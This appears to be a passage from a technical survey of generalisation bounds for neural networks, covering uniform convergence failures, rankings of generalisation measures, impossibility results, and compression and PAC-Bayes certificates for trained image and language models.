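The theorem has two versions. The first needs no special condition on the features, but it uses their average behaviour over the true distribution, which we can't compute. The second uses only the training features, but it assumes that new inputs produce features with a similar spectrum. The new features must not be much larger than the training features along the directions that the training features use, and must be negligible along the others. This assumption is itself a kind of generalisation, since a network could compress its features on the training inputs and not on new ones. Li and Xu leave verifying it as an open problem.

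For networks with nine hidden layers trained on MNIST, the Riemannian dimension fell from 64 million to 48 million as the layers of variable width grew from 64 to 4,096 neurons. The gap between training and test error ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points with no clear trend. On CIFAR10, the dimension fell from 8.8 million for a 20-layer ResNet to 2.6 million for a 110-layer one, while the gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points. With 50,000 training images, even the lowest dimension gives a bound on the gap of $\sqrt{2.58\times10^6/50{,}000}\approx7.2$, or about 720%, before constants.

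In all six ResNets, the Riemannian dimension is larger than the number of weights, because the calculation treats each convolution as a full matrix and ignores the fact that it reuses weights. To save memory, Li and Xu compressed the features to at most an eighth of their original dimension. The effective ranks reported for the two shallowest networks equal this limit, so the true ranks may be higher.

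The effective rank of the input layer falls from 384 in the shallowest network to 0 in the deepest. The images are the same in both cases, so this fall must come from the threshold and the scaling of the eigenvalues, not from learned features. The threshold and scaling depend on the weights and on the $\varepsilon$ chosen to minimise the bound. Some of the apparent compression in later layers may have the same cause.

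## Whether capacity bounds explain why trained networks generalise

Most of the bounds so far are too large to guarantee anything about a real network. People still study them because the norms and ranks in them might explain why some networks do better on new data than others. To judge whether they do, it helps to ask separately whether a bound is true, whether it is numerically small, and whether it is lower for networks with smaller generalisation gaps.

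A bound can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The spectral-norm bound is true, but for most real networks it is far above 100%. Other quantities rank networks fairly well, although nobody has proved that they limit the gap. Passing all three tests is still not enough for an explanation, because an estimate from a held-out test set passes them too. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out that such an estimate depends on every detail of the weights and the data, so it explains almost nothing.

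### Bounds that get worse with more data

More training data usually reduces test error, so a bound that ranks networks correctly should fall as $n$ grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether bounds do this on MNIST. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on training sets of different sizes, updating on one example at a time, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

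Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$. But the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. As a result, the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, despite the factor $1/\sqrt n$ in both. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error by almost two thirds and makes the bounds nearly five times as large. A bound based only on the number of parameters would have fallen. The norm bounds behaved better when each training step used more examples, so the exact rates depend on how the network is trained.

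### A classifier that fails on a copy of its training set

Although better norms might fix this particular problem, Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the underlying difficulty lies in uniform convergence itself. Their main example is a linear classifier whose behaviour we can work out by hand.

Each input has a signal part $p$ and a noise part $q$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $p=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise $q$ has $D$ independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32. $D$ is much larger than the number of training examples.

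The classifier starts with all weights at zero. Training takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase $yf(x)$ on each example, which adds $y_ix_i$ to the weights. The final weights are therefore $2nu$ on the signal part and $\sum_i y_iq_i$ on the noise part. On a new example,

$$y f(x)=\underbrace{\langle 2nu,\,2u\rangle}_{=\,4}+\;y\Big\langle\sum_i y_iq_i,\;q\Big\rangle .$$

The last term is random with mean zero and standard deviation about $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D=1{,}024\,n$, the standard deviation is 1, and the classifier is wrong only when this term falls below $-4$, which happens about 0.003% of the time.

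On a training example, the sum also contains that example's own noise, which adds $\|q_i\|^2\approx32$. This makes $yf(x)$ about 36, so training error is zero. If we copy the training set and flip the sign of every $q_i$, keeping every $p_i$ and $y_i$ the same, the contribution of 32 becomes $-32$. Then $yf(x)$ is about $-28$, and the classifier gets every example in the copy wrong.

The copy has the same distribution as an ordinary training set, because a Gaussian vector is as likely to be near $-q$ as near $q$.

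### Why a smaller class does not help

The usual response to a vacuous bound is to shrink the class to networks that training might return. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink it as far as possible. Before seeing the data, they may discard any collection of training sets with total probability at most $\delta$, and they keep only the classifiers that training returns on the remaining sets. A uniform convergence bound must be at least as large as the difference between training and test error for every classifier in this class on every remaining training set, including sets that the classifier was not trained on.

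Let $S$ be a random training set and $S'$ its copy with the noise reversed. They have the same distribution, so each is discarded with probability at most $\delta$. For $\delta\le1/4$, both are kept with probability at least one half. The classifier trained on $S$ almost always has test error below some small $\varepsilon$ and error 1 on $S'$, so this must sometimes happen when both sets are kept. The bound is then at least $1-\varepsilon$, even if every classifier in the class has test error below $\varepsilon$.

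A standard Rademacher bound gives a similar result. The weight vector has length about $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36. For linear classifiers, the main term of the bound is twice the product of the two lengths, divided by the margin times $\sqrt n$. The $\sqrt n$ cancels, so this term is about 1.9 for any $n$.

The theorem does not apply to bounds that only limit how much better a classifier does on its training set than on new data, which is all a generalisation bound has to do. The argument instead relies on the classifier doing much *worse* on $S'$ than on new data. A one-sided bound is trivially true for the restricted class, since all its members have low test error, but proving it that way requires already knowing their test error. Nagarajan and Kolter say that existing techniques bound both directions, and they extend the result to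 PAC-Bayes bounds.

The linear example is also artificial, because its distribution changes with $n$. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 neurons on a fixed distribution, with two classes spread uniformly over spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. With between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples, test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. They then projected each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even though the new set had the same distribution as an ordinary training set. This failure is an experimental observation, but the rest of the argument is the same as in the linear example.

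They conjecture that gradient descent finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small irregularities around the training points. The irregularities rarely affect new data, but they prevent uniform convergence. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* notes that uniform convergence could still succeed when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. This failure also does not contradict the classical theorem that learning a class under every distribution requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem concerns the whole learning problem, so uniform convergence may still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

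### Bounding a simpler stand-in

In the linear example, there is an easy way to get a good bound. Set the noise weights to zero, bound the resulting classifier, which has only a few weights, and then show separately that the noise weights rarely change a prediction. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this kind of argument into a general method. For a trained network $\hat f$ and any simpler stand-in $g$, which they call a *surrogate*,

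$$R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)=\big[R(\hat f)-R(g)\big]+\big[R(g)-\hat R(g)\big]+\big[\hat R(g)-\hat R(\hat f)\big].$$

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. The other two terms compare the performance of $\hat f$ and $g$, one on new data and the other on the training data, and they need separate arguments.

Negrea and colleagues test the idea on a classifier built to make uniform convergence fail. Each input is a random string of $d$ bits, with $d$ odd, and is labelled by whether most of its bits are ones. The learner misclassifies the strings made by flipping every bit of one of its $n$ training inputs and classifies all other strings correctly, so its test error is at most $n/2^d$.

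The surrogate comes from replacing the first $b$ bits of each training input with random bits, retraining, and averaging over the replacements. This leaves the expected test error unchanged and barely raises the training error. But the surrogate no longer encodes exactly which inputs to get wrong, so its error on the flipped copy falls to about $2^{-b}$. With 101-bit inputs and 50,000 examples, replacing 30 bits of each input is enough to bring the bound on the expected gap below 0.1%.

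Negrea and colleagues also apply the method to linear regression with more features than examples, where the fitted function passes exactly through noisy labels and so has zero training loss. Under suitable conditions, its test loss approaches the noise variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible value. Any uniform bound over a class that contains the fitted function with probability above two thirds must eventually exceed $1.5\sigma^2$. Their surrogate is the function that the same fitting procedure would have produced from noise-free labels. Its training loss on the noisy labels is about $\sigma^2$, close to its test loss, and uniform convergence can explain the small difference.

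The reply shows that uniform convergence can be part of a successful proof even when it fails for the trained network itself. But constructing either surrogate requires knowing how the data arose, or which part of the learned function is noise. The method also doesn't help if $g=\hat f$, because the middle term is then the original problem, or if $g$ ignores the data completely, because the whole difficulty is then in the other terms. For an image classifier trained by gradient descent, someone would still have to find a surrogate between these extremes and prove that it behaves like the network.

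### Ranking thousands of trained networks

A vacuous bound could still be informative if it correctly ranked networks by how well they generalise. To test this, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR10 with three choices for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. This gave 2,187 combinations, and repeats and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They trained almost all of them to about the same low training loss, so that differences in training loss would not explain differences in generalisation.

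They compared more than 40 measures using Kendall's $\tau$. This is the fraction of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the fraction it puts in the wrong order. The table shows some results on CIFAR10. In the last two columns, the networks in each comparison differ only in the named setting.

| Measure | All networks | Depth only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
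| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | 0.526 | −0.833 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.909 | 0.000 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| True gap with added noise (s.d. 0.02) | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.657 |

A $\tau$ of −0.537 means that the spectral-norm bound ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly, much worse than guessing. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in these experiments, but their spectral bounds were larger. Dropout also reduced the gap while increasing many of the norms. The path norm ordered about 69% of pairs correctly. The best measure in the table, at about 74%, was a form of sharpness, which measures how far one can change the weights, relative to their size, before training error reaches 10%. This quantity comes from a PAC-Bayes bound but is not itself a bound, so it does not limit the gap.

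A good overall $\tau$ can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that ranked networks by depth and otherwise at random would score 0.362, almost as high as the path norm. They therefore also changed one setting at a time and averaged the results over all seven settings. On this average, the depth-only measure scores 0.11, while the path norm scores 0.311 and sharpness 0.516.

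Dziugaite and colleagues object that averages can still hide complete failures. They argue that a theory in which a norm controls the gap should be judged by the cases where it does worst. They tested 24 measures on CIFAR10 and SVHN, a data set of house numbers, in more than 1.6 million comparisons. Each comparison changed only one of learning rate, width, depth, training-set size and data set. They repeated training with different random seeds and left out cases where the difference in gap was too small to distinguish from noise.

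Every one of the 24 measures had at least one case where it predicted the wrong direction of change every time. This is a harsh criterion, since a single bad case among thousands is enough to fail it, but the results for individual settings are also mixed:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures predicted the effect correctly. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks, which agrees with Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that norm bounds can grow.
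- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most cases, though a few based on PAC-Bayes did better. On CIFAR10, no measure was much better than a coin flip even on average.
- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 cases showed a difference in gap larger than the noise, and every measure failed almost completely in at least one of them.

The depth result conflicts with the path norm's score of 0.934 in the earlier study. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the two studies used different networks and different ranges of settings, that most of the earlier networks used dropout, and that the earlier study did not filter out noise. A measure's success in one collection of networks is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

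### What no bound can do

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that some of these failures are unavoidable, whatever measure is used. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. Such a bound would be a formula for estimating test error.

Suppose the formula can use only the trained network, the training set and the class. Take $V$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, choose the true labelling by coin flips, and draw $n\le V/2$ training examples. One learner happens to be biased towards the true labelling and returns it, so its test error is 0. Another returns a random labelling from those that fit the training examples, so its test error is about 1/4 or more, as in Seldin's birthday problem.

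In both cases, the returned function is equally likely to be any labelling that fits the training set. The formula's inputs, and therefore its outputs, have the same distribution in both cases. No number is within 1/8 of both 0 and 1/4, so for large $V$ the formula's output must be wrong by about 1/8 or more at least half the time in one of the two cases.

A formula that also takes the learning algorithm into account can estimate test error more accurately. For example, if the algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same function, the training error is a good estimate of the test error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for certain rich families of functions, no algorithm can both learn the family well and have a test error that we can estimate accurately on every distribution.

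Their example uses *parity functions*, which indicate whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of $d$ bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions differ on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns one has a test error of either 0 or 1/2. With fewer than $d$ examples, several parity functions fit the data. A learner that tends to choose some of them does well when the true function is one of those, but the same data could have come from one of the others. For the learners they study, any estimate of the test error is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14 for some true function. In a version with 11 labels, it is off by about 0.45 with probability at least 0.4.

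When the class is too rich for the amount of data, these theorems show that no bound can be close to the test error in all cases. They still allow valid bounds, bounds that are close for a particular network on particular data, and bounds that are tight under stated assumptions about the data or the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues recommend the last kind. The hard cases include arbitrary labellings, much like the coin-flip labels used to show that training-loss guarantees do not imply test performance, so the theorems do not show that a bound must be loose on naturally labelled photographs. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about which published bounds their results cover. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) puts the idea in a more general setting, where the test error is one of many probabilities that depend on the data.

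### Bounds over the weights that training visits

Another approach considers only the weights that training passes through on the actual training set. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most such bounds have roughly the form

$$\text{largest gap along the path}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of the path}+\text{dependence on the data}+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

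Early versions measured complexity by the path's fractal dimension, which describes how the number of balls needed to cover the path grows as the balls shrink. But a real training run visits finitely many points, and *Generalization Bounds using Lower Tail Exponents in Stochastic Optimizers* (2021) points out that every fractal dimension of a finite set is zero. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) instead uses quantities that make sense for finite paths. One of them is the sum of the branch lengths of the shortest tree connecting the visited points, with each length raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

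With $\alpha=0$, the sum counts branches. For 100,000 visited points, 50,000 examples and a loss of at most 1, the path's complexity terms add only about 5 percentage points to the bound.

The path's dependence on the training data is much harder to control. These bounds measure it by $I_\infty$, the logarithm of the largest factor by which this dependence raises the probability of any joint event. If one could reconstruct the training set from the path, $I_\infty$ would be at least $n$ times the information in one example. Even at one bit per example, this term would add about 1.8 to the bound, however large $n$ is. Leroux and colleagues say that no usable bound on such terms is known for deep networks trained with stochastic gradient descent or its popular variant Adam.

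Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem does not strictly apply to these bounds. The set of visited weights changes with the training set, so a classifier trained on $S$ need not perform well on $S'$. But the bound is still vacuous in the linear example because $I_\infty$ is infinite when the training set determines the weights exactly and the weights vary continuously.

The newest versions replace $I_\infty$ with an assumption of *stability*, which means that changing one training example changes the visited networks' loss on any input by at most $\beta_n$. For losses of at most 1, the resulting bound on the expected gap is at least $4\beta_n^{1/3}$. Even if $\beta_n=1/n$, this is about 11 percentage points for 50,000 examples, before counting the complexity of the path. Leroux and colleagues give no numerical values for trained networks. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in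 Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) warns that stability bounds can also be vacuous for networks that fit their training data exactly.

Assuming something about the algorithm is one of the exceptions that Gastpar and colleagues allow, but the assumption has to hold for the algorithm in question. The stability assumption fails in the linear example if we take the final weights as the visited set. Suppose we replace one training example $(p,q)$ with a new one, and consider the input $(p,-q)$ with the original label. At that input, $yf(x)$ is about $-28$ before the replacement and about 4 afterwards, so the loss changes from 1 to 0 and $\beta_n$ is at least 1. A weaker assumption, requiring stability only on average over new inputs, would avoid this problem because a new input almost never resembles a training example with its noise reversed. However, the theorems in the survey require stability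 on every input.

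## Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds for a particular trained network

The finite-class bound contains the same term, $\ln|H|$, for every network, because training might have returned any of them. A small change to the proof makes this term smaller for networks with short descriptions. This change led to the first informative bounds for overparameterised networks, although many of these bounds apply to a compressed or randomised version of the trained network.

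### Paying for the length of a description

In the proof of the finite-class bound, each network gets an equal share, $\delta/|H|$, of the allowed failure probability. The shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, give each network $f$ a weight $\pi(f)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to $f$ with failure probability $\delta\,\pi(f)$. The failure probabilities still add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ satisfies

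$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

One way to choose the weights is to write each network as a string of bits, so that no network's string is the beginning of another's. If $f$ takes $c(f)$ bits, set $\pi(f)=2^{-c(f)}$. These weights add up to at most 1, because a sequence of coin flips begins with the string for $f$ with probability $2^{-c(f)}$ and can begin with at most one network's string. This gives the *compression bound*

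$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{c(f)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

(If the strings don't mark their own ends, we must also encode their lengths, which adds about $2\ln c(f)$ to the numerator.)

With 50,000 examples and no training errors, the bound is below 100% only if the network fits into about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points between training and test error, the network must fit into about 180 bytes. A standard ResNet-18 has 11.7 million weights and takes up about 47 megabytes at 32 bits per weight.

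Code length does increase when labels are scrambled. At most $2^c$ networks can be encoded in $c$ bits or fewer, so the chance that any of them fits $n$ coin-flip labels is at most $2^{c-n}$. A network that fits them therefore almost certainly needs about $n$ bits or more. This makes the bound at least $\sqrt{\ln2/2}\approx0.59$, which is consistent with the true error of one half.

We must fix the code that assigns bit strings to networks before seeing the training data. Otherwise we could assign the one-bit string "1" to whatever network training returned, and the bound would wrongly guarantee low test error even for a network that only memorised the training examples.

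### The PAC-Bayes inequality

A code requires weights that come in discrete steps. A *PAC-Bayes bound* also handles continuous weights, because it bounds the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution. Let $P$ be a distribution over networks chosen before seeing the data, called the *prior*, and let $Q$ be any distribution chosen afterwards, called the *posterior*. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

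$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}R(f)\le\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The first term on the right is the average training loss of networks drawn from $Q$. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}$, is zero when $Q=P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates on networks unlikely under $P$. If $Q$ always returns the same network $f$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(f))$, as in the compression bound. The remaining logarithm is only about 9 for 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$.

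The proof uses the divergence between two error rates,

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

For one fixed network, the average of $e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(f)\|R(f))}$ over training sets is at most $2\sqrt n$. It is still at most $2\sqrt n$ if we also average over networks drawn from $P$. By Markov's inequality, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, the average over $P$ alone is at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$. A general inequality, $\mathbb E_Q[X]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_P[e^X]$, then transfers the result from $P$ to any $Q$:

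$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat R(Q)$ and $R(Q)$ are the average losses under $Q$. The square-root version follows because $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge2(p-q)^2$, but the kl version is much tighter when the training error is small.

The proof averages over training sets while holding the network fixed, which is valid only if $P$ does not depend on the training set. If we could choose $P$ after training, we could set $P=Q$ and make the divergence zero. With 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap would then be about one percentage point, even for a network that had memorised random labels.

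### The first informative numbers

Langford and Caruana had computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden neurons. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first informative values for networks with many more weights than training examples. Their prior is a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights $w^0$, with variance $\lambda$ for every weight. Their posterior is a Gaussian centred on weights $w$, with a separate variance $s_i$ for each weight. The divergence is

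$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{s_i}{\lambda}-1-\ln\frac{s_i}{\lambda}+\frac{(w_i-w^0_i)^2}{\lambda}\right].$$

A weight adds nothing to the KL divergence if its mean has not moved from the prior's and it can vary as freely as under the prior. If its standard deviation must instead be a hundredth of the prior's, it adds about 4.1 nats. The total can therefore be small even with millions of weights, provided most of them have little effect on the network's output.

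Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. After training each network in the usual way, they ran gradient descent on $w$, the $s_i$ and $\lambda$ to minimise the training loss plus the complexity penalty. They fixed a list of possible values for $\lambda$ in advance and split the failure probability among them.

For a network with 600 hidden neurons and 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144, or about 0.01 per weight, and the bound on test error was 16.1%. The square-root version would have given about 24%. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%. With random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound was vacuous.

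These bounds apply to networks with random noise in their weights. The noisy networks had test errors of about 3.4%, compared with 1.3–1.8% for the original ones. The original weights lay close to the centre of the noise distribution, but Dziugaite and Roy did not prove a bound for them.

### Arora and colleagues: bounds through compression

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, start from a trained network $f$ and look for a simpler one that behaves similarly on the training set. The simpler network $g_A$ has a list $A$ of $q$ parameters, each with at most $r$ possible values. It may also use a *helper string*, such as a list of random numbers, fixed before seeing the training data. The network $f$ is *compressible* at level $\gamma$ if some $g_A$ has every output score within $\gamma$ of the corresponding score of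 $f$, on every training input. Their theorem states that, with high probability over the training set, some such $A$ satisfies

$$P(g_A\text{ is wrong})\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r}{n}}\right),$$

where $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is the margin-based training error from the spectral-norm bound.

There are only $r^q$ possible networks $g_A$, so this is the finite-class bound with $\ln|H|=q\ln r$. If $g_A$ gets a training example wrong, $f$ must have a small margin on it. (Strictly, the threshold should be $2\gamma$, because the correct score and the best wrong score can each move by $\gamma$.)

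The theorem bounds the test error of the compressed network $g_A$, not that of the original network $f$. The two networks agree closely on the training inputs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they agree elsewhere. Arora and colleagues left this gap for future work. In *Compression Implies Generalization*, Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) later developed a framework that extends the bounds to the original network.

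To compress a layer, Arora and colleagues choose random matrices with entries $\pm1$ in advance and record only how strongly the layer's weight matrix correlates with each one. They reconstruct an approximate weight matrix from these correlations. The reconstruction errors resemble Gaussian noise, and in trained networks such noise tends to fade as it passes through later layers.

They measure this effect with the *layer cushion* $\mu_\ell$. For an input $z$ to layer $\ell$, it compares the actual output length $\|W_\ell z\|$ with $\|W_\ell\|_F\|z\|$ and takes the smallest ratio over the training set. A second cushion, $\mu_{\ell\to}$, is the smallest such ratio for the combined effect of the layers from $\ell$ to any later one, capped at one over the square root of the layer's width. If $\tau$ is the largest factor by which the ReLU shrinks a layer's output, the error of the compressed network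 is at most

$$\hat R_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2L^2\max_i\|f(x_i)\|^2}{\gamma^2n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{\mu_\ell^2\,\mu_{\ell\to}^2}}\right),$$

provided the network responds almost linearly to the compression noise. The product of spectral norms no longer appears.

On a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR10, the formula gave the twelfth layer about 23,000 effective parameters, or 1% of its 2.4 million weights. But it gave the sixth layer about 3.5 million, nearly six times its actual number of weights. With 50,000 training images, the sixth layer alone makes the bound at least $\sqrt{3.5\times10^6/50{,}000}\approx8$, even though this calculation omits depth, constants and logarithms. The bound is therefore vacuous, though it is orders of magnitude better than the earlier norm bounds in the comparison. Both the bound and the test error continued to improve after the training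 error had reached almost zero.

### Counting the bits of compressed networks

Zhou and colleagues applied the code-length approach to networks they had compressed, and in 2019 published non-vacuous bounds at the scale of ImageNet. Removing weights (pruning) or storing them with fewer bits can shorten the code. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues shortened it further with a method that *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes as a combination of subspace compression and quantisation. One trains a short vector $z$, rather than every weight separately, and sets the weights to $w^0+Az$, where $A$ is a random matrix fixed in advance. Only a rounded version of $z$ then has to be encoded.

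The comparison table in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this helped. For a small convolutional network with about 1% test error on MNIST, the bound fell from about 46% (Zhou and colleagues) to 11.6% (Lotfi and colleagues). Lotfi and colleagues also obtained bounds of 58.2% on CIFAR10 and 94.6% on CIFAR100, where random guessing gives errors of 90% and 99%. These bounds again apply to the compressed networks.

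### What counts as an example in a language model

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. Its usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, but the compression bound needs one. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) therefore smooth the predictions by mixing the model's probabilities with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over $V$ tokens, so the loss can't exceed $\ln(V/\alpha)$. For 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.001$, this limit is about 17.7, which makes the square-root term in the bound 17.7 times as large as it would be for a loss between 0 and 1. Uniform guessing has a loss of about 10.8, so a useful bound has to be lower than that.

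The other difficulty is that neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so they are not $n$ independent examples. If the documents are independent, we can instead treat each one as a single example. The bound then has its usual meaning, but $n$ is much smaller.

It is also possible to count tokens. For a model fixed in advance, let $Z_t$ be the loss on token $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Subtract from it the expected loss given all the earlier tokens. The differences have mean zero whatever came before, so they form a *martingale*, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

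$$P\left(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb E[Z_t\mid\text{earlier tokens}]-Z_t\Big)\ge\varepsilon\right)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

We can combine this with code lengths as before, with $n$ now the number of tokens. However, the result bounds the expected loss if we redrew each next token after the *same* training contexts. It does not directly limit the loss on new documents.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi and colleagues use a martingale bound that also accounts for the variance of the losses. When compute is divided optimally between model size and data, the number of weights per training token stays roughly constant as models grow, so the bound's complexity penalty per token need not increase. They argue that larger models also have less variable losses and weights that are easier to round, which reduces the bound.

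### Certifying the unmodified network

Bazinet and colleagues obtain a bound for the original network by comparing it with a simpler surrogate, an idea that Negrea and colleagues had used in theoretical examples. If $f$ is the trained network and $g$ the surrogate, then $f$ can only be wrong where $g$ is wrong or the two disagree, so

$$R(f)\le R(g)+P\big(f(x)\text{ and }g(x)\text{ give different classes}\big).$$

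A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits $R(g)$, the error of the compressed or randomised network $g$. Estimating how often $g$ disagrees with the original network requires fresh inputs but no labels. The table gives the resulting bounds in per cent.

| Method used to bound the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a random subset, test on the rest | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Code length | 3.45 | 35.06 |
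| PAC-Bayes | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Norm bound for the original network, without a surrogate | $3.1\times10^8$ | $3.8\times10^{21}$ |
| *Measured test error of the original network* | 0.50 | 5.84 |

The best result on each data set comes from an ordinary held-out test, in which the surrogate is trained on a random subset of the labelled examples and tested on the rest. For the code-length and PAC-Bayes results, Bazinet and colleagues first trained the surrogate on 20% of the MNIST training set, or on half or more of the CIFAR10 training set, and computed the bound on other examples. On CIFAR10, the later changes took only about 30 bytes to encode and improved the network little or not at all.

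The theorem also requires that the original network was not trained on the inputs used to measure disagreement. Bazinet and colleagues say that these inputs were not used in training, but they took the inputs from the training set and also say that the original networks were trained on all of it. If the networks were trained on the disagreement inputs, the certificates are not valid.

The bound is also unavoidably looser whenever the surrogate is less accurate than the original network. On CIFAR10 the code-length surrogate had a test error of 14.95%, so it must disagree with the original on at least 9.1% of inputs. These rates sum to about 24%, and the method could not give a bound below that even with unlimited data.

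Bazinet and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models to classify product reviews as positive or negative, with each review as one example. They used a loss that is always below 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the measured test loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152 and the test loss was 0.010.

Göring and colleagues get tighter bounds on CIFAR10 by looking at the numbers a network computes in its last hidden layer. They divide the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. On the remaining part, they classify each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the hidden layer. The error of the full network is then at most the sum of three probabilities:

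- the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong;
- it disagrees with the network trained on four parts;
- that network disagrees with the network trained on all the data.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR10, the three measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With allowances for sampling error, the bound was 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR100, the bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%.

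All three rates are held-out estimates, and the comparison with the full network uses the standard test images without their labels. The nearest-neighbour step does not make the certificate tighter, because testing the network trained on four parts directly on the labelled fifth part would give an error no larger than the sum of the nearest-neighbour error and the disagreement. The step is useful mainly for diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues penalised networks for giving similar hidden-layer outputs to images of the same class, training accuracy stayed near 100%, but the nearest-neighbour classifier and the network both did worse on new data.

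They also report much lower bounds of 1.4% on CIFAR10 and 23.1% on ImageNet using DINOv2, a large pretrained network. These bounds apply to a nearest-neighbour classifier built from the network's features, not to the network's own predictions.

### Do learned priors amount to holding out data?

Many of the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior learned from part of the training data and compute the bound on the rest. The bound is valid because the prior does not depend on the examples used to compute it. The main criticism is that almost all the learning happens before the bound applies. In the CIFAR10 experiments of Bazinet and colleagues, the divergence between posterior and prior was only 1.6. The two were nearly the same, so the bound is close to an ordinary test of the pretrained network on held-out data. It does not explain why the network that forms the prior generalised from its own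 training examples.

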